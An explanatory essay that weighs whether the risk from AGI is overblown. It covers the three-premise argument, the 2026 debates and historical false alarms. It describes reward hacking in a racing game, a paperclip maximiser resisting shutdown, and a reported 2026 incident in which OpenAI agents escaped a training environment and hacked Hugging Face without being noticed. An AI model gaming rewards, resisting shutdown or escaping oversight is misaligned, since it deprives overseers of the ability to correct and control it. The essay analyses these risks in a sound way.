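# Is the Risk from AGI Overblown? The Arguments, and How the Wording of the Question Affects the Answer

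## What the argument is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. It could, for instance, draft a contract, repair a company's software and plan a drug trial to a professional standard. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, are competing to build more capable systems. Some of their own researchers believe the result could kill everyone. Other people, including some who think highly of the technology, call that fear exaggerated, though they disagree about which part.

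The worry long predates today's chatbots. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good observed that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design even better machines, as Brookings recounts in *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause their biggest training runs for six months. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that it also drew heartfelt criticism from many people who work on AI policy. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By the Paris summit of 2025 policymakers had largely turned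 to other topics. The debate resumed in September 2026, much more intensely than before.

### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom, quoted by Brookings, defines it as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify because it can only play chess, whereas a superintelligence would also outdo the best chemists, diplomats and experts in nearly every other intellectual field. Many who expect superintelligence think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI good enough at AI research helps build its successor, the successor does the same work better and faster, and the cycle repeats until people can no longer follow it.

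An AI system is misaligned when it acts on aims that its makers or users did not intend. Brookings describes a small, harmless case in which developers trained a program to play a racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would lead it to win. The program learned to go in circles collecting points instead of heading for the finish. The mismatch between the reward and the developers' goal caused this behavior, with no malice or consciousness involved.

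Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. For example, if a system had copied itself onto thousands of computers its makers could not reach, switching off one copy would not stop the others. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing loss of control; they would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

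An event in July 2026 fell well short of that but alarmed many people. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped a closed training environment, coordinated in ways OpenAI had not anticipated, and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. Oversight failed, but OpenAI could still switch the agents off.

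Catastrophic and existential risks are also different. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity would survive, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a virus that kills ten million people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. By that definition, an existential disaster might kill no one. For example, people might live comfortably under AI systems that ran every government and army and that nobody could ever again overrule.

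A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number alone conveys very little, because people apply it to different events and dates. Axios cites an estimate of 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a "catastrophic outcome", and 99.99 per cent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, neither with a date. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with Liron Shapira, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan put his p(doom) for 2050 at "literally zero". He also gave a 5 per cent chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by then, which many people would call doom. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, puts the odds at 10 to 20 per cent, but told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

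### The case in three premises

Stripped down, the argument for serious risk makes three claims.

1. AI will come to far surpass people at nearly every intellectual task.
2. AI of that kind may pursue aims that people do not want.
3. People may be unable to stop it.

Bostrom's best-known example appears in all of them. Someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making paper clips, and it diverts resources from everything else to make more. When people try to shut it down, it resists because a shutdown would mean fewer paper clips. It probably wins, since it is far cleverer than they are. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) calls this story preposterous. Its defenders mean it as an illustration rather than a forecast. They think almost any goal, even an innocent one, could lead a system to resist being shut down.

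Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the probability of the outcome is the probability of the first, times that of the second if the first holds, times that of the third if both do. To use invented numbers, someone who gives 90 per cent to AI far surpassing people, 50 per cent to such AI then pursuing unwanted aims, and 40 per cent to people then failing to stop it arrives at 18 per cent. Someone else who agrees about how capable AI will become and how hard it would be to stop, but gives only 2 per cent to unwanted aims, arrives at less than 1 per cent, which is 25 times lower. These totals are probabilities of losing control to a system with unwanted aims. Extinction is a further step, since a system that people cannot stop might still leave them alive.

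A sceptic needs to reject only one step of the argument. Pinker rejects the first, objecting to the picture of intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. Narayanan accepts the early steps and expects AI to begin improving itself within a year. He rejects the last step because he thinks many AI systems will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can gain control of the future. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, told Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" about as pressing as an alien landing. Yet he has argued that something like AGI may already exist. All three are sceptics, but a reply that works against one of them may not answer the others at all.

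Critics can also argue that the response is out of proportion without disputing the chain. In July 2025, Brookings granted that existential risk would have to be faced eventually but said that policymakers should meanwhile spend most of their effort on more urgent problems. That ranking relied on signs that progress was slowing. The models released since have not borne out those signs, so the ranking now needs other support.

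An AI system without unwanted aims could still cause disaster by doing exactly what a terrorist or dictator asks. Someone who rejects the three-premise argument can therefore still think AI is very dangerous. Axios lists such misuse and loss of control as the two paths to disaster that experts generally worry about. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Carl Franzen (2026) says he fears people who use AI to oppress and kill other people more than he fears the AI.

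### Who holds what

The most pessimistic people in this debate expect extinction unless humanity refrains from building superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state this view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Others put the risk at tens of per cent or less and want precautions. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, for example, put it at 20 per cent in June 2026 and called for better safety research and for international agreements to slow development, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*.

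People who see AI as an ordinary technology expect it to cause harm the way earlier technologies did, through carelessness and ill will, and they favor familiar remedies. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims about them. They see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but add that software can do terrible damage without volition.

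People who think present harms matter more say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing to workers, to people misjudged by automated decisions, and to public information. Others want development to go faster because they think delay does more harm than it prevents. The best-known label for this group is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which Narayanan once used but has since dropped.

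Plenty of people hold more than one of these positions. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* warned in 2023 that those worried about existing harms and those worried about future powerful systems were hardening into two groups, in a conflict based on identity. Identity is a bad basis for choosing a view on any of the three premises, and worrying about biased software today doesn't commit anyone to a low estimate of danger later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, fits no single camp. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he says that AI is already causing harm, that many further risks are real and that extinction by 2030 is a fantasy.

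### Why the quarrel grew loud in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested.

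Coxon's resignation became a public alarm because a senior colleague agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger also said that current models pose no extinction threat, that Anthropic is trying its best, and that it does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon also distinguished current models from future ones on CNN, saying that today's models might at worst cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, backed the thread in a personal capacity, as LBC reported in *'They're gambling with our lives'*.

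Some of the mockery that followed ignored this limit. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* found the claims laughable when applied to the AI products now on sale and assured readers that autocorrect would not exterminate humanity, which neither man had said it would. The article made a better point when it observed that most of the insiders who predict doom keep building the technology they fear, and it suspected them of wanting the public to accept AI as inevitable. Coxon does not fit this criticism well, since he left and suggested a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities.

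Marcus offered a more useful way to weigh Coxon's testimony, by separating what he knows about the companies from what he predicts about AI. Coxon can report what people at the two companies think because he spent three years inside them, but that gives him no special authority on what AI will do by 2030. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates, but defended him against personal attacks, including an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. The distinction also weakens the case made by Coxon's admirers, because a sincere belief shared widely among engineers shows that the warning is not a publicity stunt, but does not show that it is true. Coxon's evidence about the companies' conduct was also thinner than the opening post suggested. Mint reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what the pressure to win would lead it to do.

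Hubinger's number caused an argument. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* questioned where such estimates come from, but also chided left-leaning critics for reflexively dismissing the warnings. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the percentages were beside the point because the industry had set the terms of the debate and journalists had accepted them.

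By then the most prominent opponents in the argument were Alexander and Pinker. On 20 September Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts about AI, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in his open letter, calling such debates a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in writing. Alexander answered them one at a time in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and accused him of writing dishonourably on the subject. They disagree less about practical matters than their tone suggests. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, admits to having underestimated language models, and wants careful safety engineering under independent oversight. The two men disagree about how likely extinction is, and whether that probability justifies slowing the technology down.

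Companies and governments acted in the same weeks. OpenAI announced that it would hold back its latest model over safety concerns, Singal reports. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists a White House summit with the heads of AI laboratories and a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation concerns risks to consumers, so it is not evidence for the claim about extinction, but it makes it harder to say that only science fiction enthusiasts worry about these companies.

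Pinker (2026) published a long rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. He put Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and criticized *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander had co-written in April 2025. Pinker pointed out that 2027, which the forecasters had called the most likely year, was about six weeks away. In the scenario he quotes from the forecast, the AI releases its biological weapons in mid-2030.

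## What it means to call a risk overblown

Someone who calls a risk overblown is comparing the risk people perceive with the risk the evidence warrants, but the word doesn't specify where the two differ. It can mean at least five things, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

1. The probability is lower than people say. Someone might put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10 and still agree that it would kill everyone and could happen soon.
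2. The harm is smaller. Someone might think AI systems will very probably escape human control, yet expect the result to be a month of blackouts and failed payments.
3. The danger is further off. Someone might expect in 2080 what others expect in 2030, and think it just as likely and just as deadly.
4. It gets too much attention. Someone might accept every estimate and still think that legislators who spend half their time on AI are neglecting pandemics.
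5. The proposed remedies cost too much. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Prospect quotes, has written that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If delay costs enough lives, a pause could be a mistake even if the danger is as great as its supporters believe.

People can also accept one of these claims and believe the opposite of another. A risk may be less likely than the most alarming warnings suggest and still get too little attention, because hardly anyone is working on it.

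Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. For instance, Pinker's complaint about the dates in *AI 2027* supports the third claim, which is about timing. A missed date is some reason to trust the forecasters less on other matters, but arriving later does not make a disaster smaller or less likely.

### When an exaggeration changes the decision

The usual way to combine the first two senses is expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction gives 80 million expected deaths. A chance of 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000, gives 800,000. These figures are averages over what might happen, and in the second case the most likely number of deaths by far is zero. Still, 800,000 is more than the 250,000 to 500,000 people influenza kills each year, according to figures that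 Hansen and Tickner cite in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

Suppose someone believes the chance of extinction is 20 per cent when the evidence supports 2 per cent. A sceptic would be right to say he is exaggerating tenfold. But a 2 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths is 160 million expected deaths, roughly twice the death toll of the Second World War, so few other problems would outrank it.

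Whether his error matters depends on what he wants to do about the danger. Suppose a treaty would halve the risk but delay new medicines, and 50 million people would die because of the delay. If the risk is 20 per cent, the treaty saves an expected 800 million lives, and if it is 2 per cent, 80 million. The treaty is worth having in both cases, so the exaggeration makes no difference. At 0.1 per cent it saves only 4 million and does far more harm than good. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can therefore want the same policy, but another factor of ten would put them on opposite sides.

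Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size leaves out some things people reasonably care about. As Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, this treats a likely small loss and an unlikely huge one as equal whenever the products match. Most people also ask whether those in danger chose the risk, whether they can influence it, and who bears the harm. A sceptic and a worried person may agree on the expected loss from AI and still disagree about whether a few companies should be allowed to impose that risk on everyone else.

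### When the probability is tiny

Expected loss has another weakness. However small the probability, the product is large if the harm is large enough, so a sufficiently wild story could determine what everyone does. Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is then 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

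Critics can say that people who warn about AI argue as the mugger does, by naming an enormous harm, admitting that it is improbable, and demanding action anyway. The comparison is fair if the probability is minute and nothing supports it except the speaker's word, but it fails at the probabilities most people in this debate discuss. A 1 per cent risk is 100 trillion times as likely as the mugger's magic, and even a 0.01 per cent risk is a trillion times as likely. Governments already take odds like these seriously, and worrying about them is part of an engineer's job. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 study of American nuclear power which put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year that a reactor runs.

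Philosophers have not agreed on a cut-off between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 10 quadrillion. But the problem mostly disappears for anyone who counts only people now alive. A one-in-a-billion chance that all 8 billion of them die is an expected loss of eight deaths, which ordinary arithmetic can rank below many other dangers. At such odds, the mugger is hard to refuse only if everyone who might live in the future is also counted, because nobody knows how many people that could be.

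*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a new version of the dialogue on that point. This mugger wants a pint of beer, and he appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act could alter it, rather than promising magic. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* replies that the case for working on such causes is the same kind of case as the one for voting. One ballot almost never decides an election, yet few people think voters are being tricked. This reply works when the overall risk is substantial and only each person's contribution is tiny, but it doesn't help someone whose estimate of the overall risk is itself a guess at a tiny probability, such as one in a trillion.

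### Catastrophe or extinction as the standard

Whether to count future people also matters to a dispute over which disasters deserve the most effort. Breakthrough Journal argues that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, and that far-fetched routes to it have drawn attention away from plausible catastrophes. Its main example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of how AI might wipe out humanity. By the magazine's account, RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. Yet RAND found it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by secretly producing vast amounts of potent greenhouse gases. The magazine reasonably asks why an AI able to commandeer that much industry could not build more warheads.

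RAND asked only about extinction, so it was not a mistake to leave out a war with survivors. The omission would be a mistake if a government treated RAND's extinction scenarios as a complete list of what to prevent.

Defenders of the extinction standard reply that extinction also removes every later generation. Survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity could have descendants and rebuild, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. The choice of standard then reverses the ranking of some risks. A 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people means 10 million expected deaths. A 0.1 per cent chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths among people now alive, slightly fewer. Including the trillion future people raises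 the expected loss from extinction to about a billion lives.

Critics can object that people who never exist cannot lose anything. That is an ethical question, which facts about AI will not settle. Critics can also object that the trillion is made up, and that whoever picks the number can win any argument with it, as the mugger does. This objection is weaker than it looks here, because giving each future life a hundredth of the weight of a present one still yields about 18 million, well above 10 million.

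Many precautions serve both standards. Tighter security at biological laboratories, for example, would reduce the chance of both a pandemic that kills millions and one that kills everybody. The standards differ on measures such as sealed shelters, which might preserve the species but save very few people. They also differ on a permanent loss of human power that kills nobody, which would not be counted under a standard based only on deaths.

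### How alarm grows and shrinks

Kasperson and colleagues drew on communication theory to explain why dangers that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public alarm. In their account, news of a danger passes through "amplification stations", such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station strengthens some parts of the message and weakens or drops others. Alarm tends to grow with the volume of coverage, open disagreement among experts, drama, and the images that certain words call up, such as a mushroom cloud for nuclear power. People then act on what they have heard, and their actions have further effects.

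Those effects can exceed the original harm. Kasperson and colleagues thought that probably nobody would die from the radioactivity released at Three Mile Island in 1979. Yet the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. Operators around the world also shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, which added danger because those are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

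Attenuation is the same process in reverse. The paper's examples include smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that can collect inside houses. All were serious and well documented, but the public took comparatively little interest. Some attenuation is necessary, because people could not function if they worried about every hazard at once, but it can also leave them without protection they need.

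Alarm also depends on what people take an event to mean. A train crash that kills many passengers may change little because people understand trains, while a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause an uproar because it suggests that worse will follow. The paper lists events likely to have this effect. One is a resignation on grounds of conscience, which the public may take as a sign that managers are hiding the risk. Another is waste escaping from a hazardous site, which suggests that the managers are not in control. Two events in the AI news of 2026, Coxon's departure from Anthropic and the escape of OpenAI's agents, closely resemble these. The resemblance helps explain why both got so much attention, but it does not settle whether the public drew the right conclusion from them.

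Kasperson and colleagues go further and deny that there is a "true" risk that society then "distorts". If they were right, nobody could correctly call a risk overblown or neglected. Their own examples make this hard to accept. Smoking, for instance, counts as a risk that society attenuates, or plays down, only because it does more harm than the level of public concern suggested. Their point does hold in a more modest form, because people have to decide which harms count, and these may include lost trust or unfairness. But once people have chosen an outcome and a date, such as the death of every human by 2050, it will either happen or not, and the evidence will support some estimates of its probability better than others.

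The philosopher Günther Anders, writing after Hiroshima, gave a reason to expect people to underreact to the very largest harms. He thought people had become able to produce things whose consequences they could not imagine, and he called this the "Promethean gap". Someone may know that a chain of events could kill everyone and still feel almost nothing about it. Prospect applies the idea to AI, arguing that people can imagine one dead child, but a thousand become a statistic, and nobody can photograph the extinction of humanity. People can picture the mushroom clouds of a nuclear war or the hospitals in a pandemic, but they describe loss of control over AI in terms of probabilities and alignment failures.

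Anders gives people good reason to distrust their own calm, since an apocalypse is hard to picture. But his argument doesn't support any particular warning, because an apocalypse that will never happen is just as hard to picture as one that will.

### Three past alarms

Hansen and Tickner searched the history of health and environmental regulation for false alarms. Of 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of overreacting, they confirmed only four as false alarms. About a third of the cases involved real dangers, such as acid rain, and in another third the science remained unsettled. This doesn't mean that warnings are nearly always right, because a case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists had later become highly confident that the suspected danger was absent. The scare over autism and the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine did not count, because no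 regulator had restricted the vaccine.

Many people remember the Y2K bug as a false alarm. It arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 their programs might read "00" as 1900. Scientific American put the worldwide cost of repairs at more than $250 billion. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, gives $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for that estimate is poor. When the power stayed on after midnight, many people decided that consultants had invented the problem.

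That conclusion ignores the preparedness paradox: when precautions prevent harm, the absence of harm looks like proof that they were unnecessary. The outcome alone doesn't show whether people averted a danger or the danger never existed, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and in this case some of it came from tests. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants forward to the end of 1999, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried the same thing, its computers shut down the reactor. The repairs also missed a few faults. Thomas describes a program used by nine hospitals that miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome test results.

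Freakonomics' *Was the Y2K threat real, imagined, or invented?* raises a good counter-argument for sceptics. If the danger was real, some of the small businesses and poor countries that failed to prepare should have suffered badly. The Conversation answers that software patches went out worldwide, so places that did little, such as South Korea and Russia, benefited from other people's work. That is probably right, but it also means there is no comparison group to show how bad Y2K would have been without the repairs.

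Newsday quotes John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's Y2K council, as saying that he knew nobody working on the problem who doubted that they had avoided "a major risk of systemic failure". As with Coxon's colleagues, this shows that they were sincere, but not much more. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, also thinks the danger was serious, but his account is more useful because he concedes that suppliers, consultants and headline-seekers exaggerated it and that computer systems turned out to depend on one another less than people had feared. One practitioner told CIO, in *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?*, that about 70 per cent of the concern had been unfounded but that the checking was necessary anyway. On these accounts, Y2K was overblown in the first two senses, but most of the remedy was still worth paying for.

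The Y2K case supports only a narrow conclusion about AI. If people take heavy precautions for years and no disaster follows, that will not prove the warnings were false. The case is not evidence that AI is dangerous, and careless use of the same reasoning could excuse any failed prediction. The two problems also differ greatly. Engineers knew what the Y2K fault was and when it would occur, and they could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody can find out what a superintelligence would do that way.

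The swine flu affair of 1976 is a better guide to acting on uncertain odds. In late January, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza virus, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. David Sencer, the director of what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommended vaccinating the entire American population, and President Ford agreed. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. The pandemic never came, but doctors found Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them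 fatal, and officials stopped the programme.

The experts had not necessarily overestimated the risk just because the pandemic never came. *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of a history that draws on interviews with the participants, reports that most of Sencer's advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent. An event with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen, so the absence of a pandemic is hardly evidence against their estimates. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans, so at the advisers' odds a repeat meant between 1,400 and 14,000 expected deaths, far more than the vaccine appears to have caused. Sencer and Millar, who helped run the programme and had reputations to protect, still argued thirty years later that overreaction is the better mistake when lives are at stake. The expected deaths give their view some support, though they grant that starting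 vaccination on the basis of Fort Dix alone is open to serious question.

The remedy was less well planned. One adviser, the public health professor Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should store the vaccine instead of using it. Sencer's staff had an argument against waiting, since the vaccine took two weeks to work and infected air travellers could spread the disease sooner. But the committee never debated Alexander's question or the probabilities. An account of the affair from the National Academies suggests that the members missed a chance to examine each other's reasons, because people who put different numbers on a likelihood have to ask why they disagree.

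Officials also expected blame whatever they did. One told the interviewers that a pandemic would wreck the CDC, but that without one they would be accused of crying wolf. Harvey Fineberg, who studied the affair, told WNYC Studios that such decisions have a "damned if you do, damned if you don't character", but that long-term credibility matters too. People who warn about AI have the same problem. If a costly precaution is taken against something that doesn't happen, the next warning may be harder to believe, even if the precaution and the warning were both justified.

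The episode supports responding in stages, preparing early and agreeing in advance what evidence would justify going further. It is much less useful for estimating the probability of an AI disaster, because influenza experts could look back at the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. Waiting for evidence also works only if the evidence arrives in time, which Sencer's staff doubted for influenza and many people doubt for AI.

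Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in 2008, critics warned that its collisions might create a black hole, or a strange form of matter, that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth, but this is weaker evidence of its safety than it seems, because nobody would have survived to report the opposite result. The cosmic-ray record is stronger evidence, and physicists had it before they started the collider.

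The collider case shows that a disaster can be improbable even when its mechanism is frightening and 8 billion lives are at stake. It cannot show that the fear of AGI is equally unfounded, because there is no comparable natural evidence about machines more intelligent than their makers.

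## Whether AI will far surpass people, and how soon

The argument for serious risk begins with the claim that AI will far surpass people at nearly every intellectual task. An AI could do so without knowing everything or always being right. Some sceptics think AI will never far surpass people, while others think it will, but decades from now.

### Why progress might not stop at human level

The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and it can't be copied. Computers have none of these limits, and no known law of nature makes human ability the maximum. In chess, computers overtook the best human players and kept improving. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted teams of one person and one computer, believing they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By the mid-2010s, adding a person no longer helped. Chess is a favourable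 case for AI because the rules are fully specified and a program can play itself millions of times, whereas a program that designs drugs must wait for people to test them.

Language models have improved at many tasks at the same time. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander now credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, said that he and the company's chatbot, Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. That claim was still unverified, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

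Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. A computer cannot check a foreign policy or a business plan in the same way. The standard tests of AI, called benchmarks, also tend to use questions with clear answers, and they cannot measure further improvement once the best models get nearly everything right.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that harder tests can take over from easier ones. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* calls it the most common measure of AI capabilities and describes its rise as steady and rapid. The index ranks models well, but its points have no natural meaning, so it doesn't directly measure how far AI is from outdoing a good scientist.

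METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, uses a more intuitive measure called a time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with an eight-hour time horizon would succeed at half the tasks that take a professional a full working day. Few employers would accept that failure rate. People confuse the time horizon with how long a model can keep working. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours. A skilled person may need much less time to do the same work, so this figure is not a time horizon.

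### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress in AI research matters more than progress elsewhere because it would make all other advances come sooner. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team studied test results for released and unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. But people still ran the research, and METR judged that AI could not yet by itself make highly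 significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

The estimate of 1.9 is quite uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

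Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Rodriguez adds that the redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure.

Still, the blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi also explains that outsiders could miss the acceleration because they see only the models Anthropic has released. From those alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make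 that reading much harder to defend.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that what she calls a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if this acceleration compounds from one model to the next. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

### Whether intelligence is one thing

Pinker explained most fully why he does not think of intelligence as a single quantity in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The same basketball strategy can be clever if a team is trying to win and stupid if it is trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expected "just better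 and better gadgets" instead of a superintelligence. He saw no reason why a program that drives superbly would also be a good babysitter, and he noted that even Einstein gave poor advice on world politics.

Alexander replies that abilities go together in practice. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element the general factor, or *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI, Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. A model's overall ability therefore predicts fairly well how it will do on a particular test.

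Pinker had partly answered this in 2022. He accepted that *g* is a meaningful statistic for people, but compared it to horsepower, a useful number that doesn't explain how cars move. He is right, but the argument for risk doesn't depend on *g* explaining how intelligence works, just as we can predict that a car with 500 horsepower will outrun a similar car with 50 without knowing how either one moves. The argument would be much weaker if some essential skill had stopped improving while the others rose, and that is possible even with a factor that explains 80 per cent of the variation. Alexander grants that AI is still worse than people at some things, but he expects further progress to carry even its weakest skills past human level.

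He also cites a 2017 mock paper in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. They argued that size is not a single quantity, since a snake is long but low and some people are tall but thin. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any reasonable standard. Similarly, it may be unclear which of two talented people is more intelligent, but there would be little doubt that a system that beat both at almost everything was more intelligent than either. The parody counters the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but it gives no reason to think anyone can build a superintelligent system.

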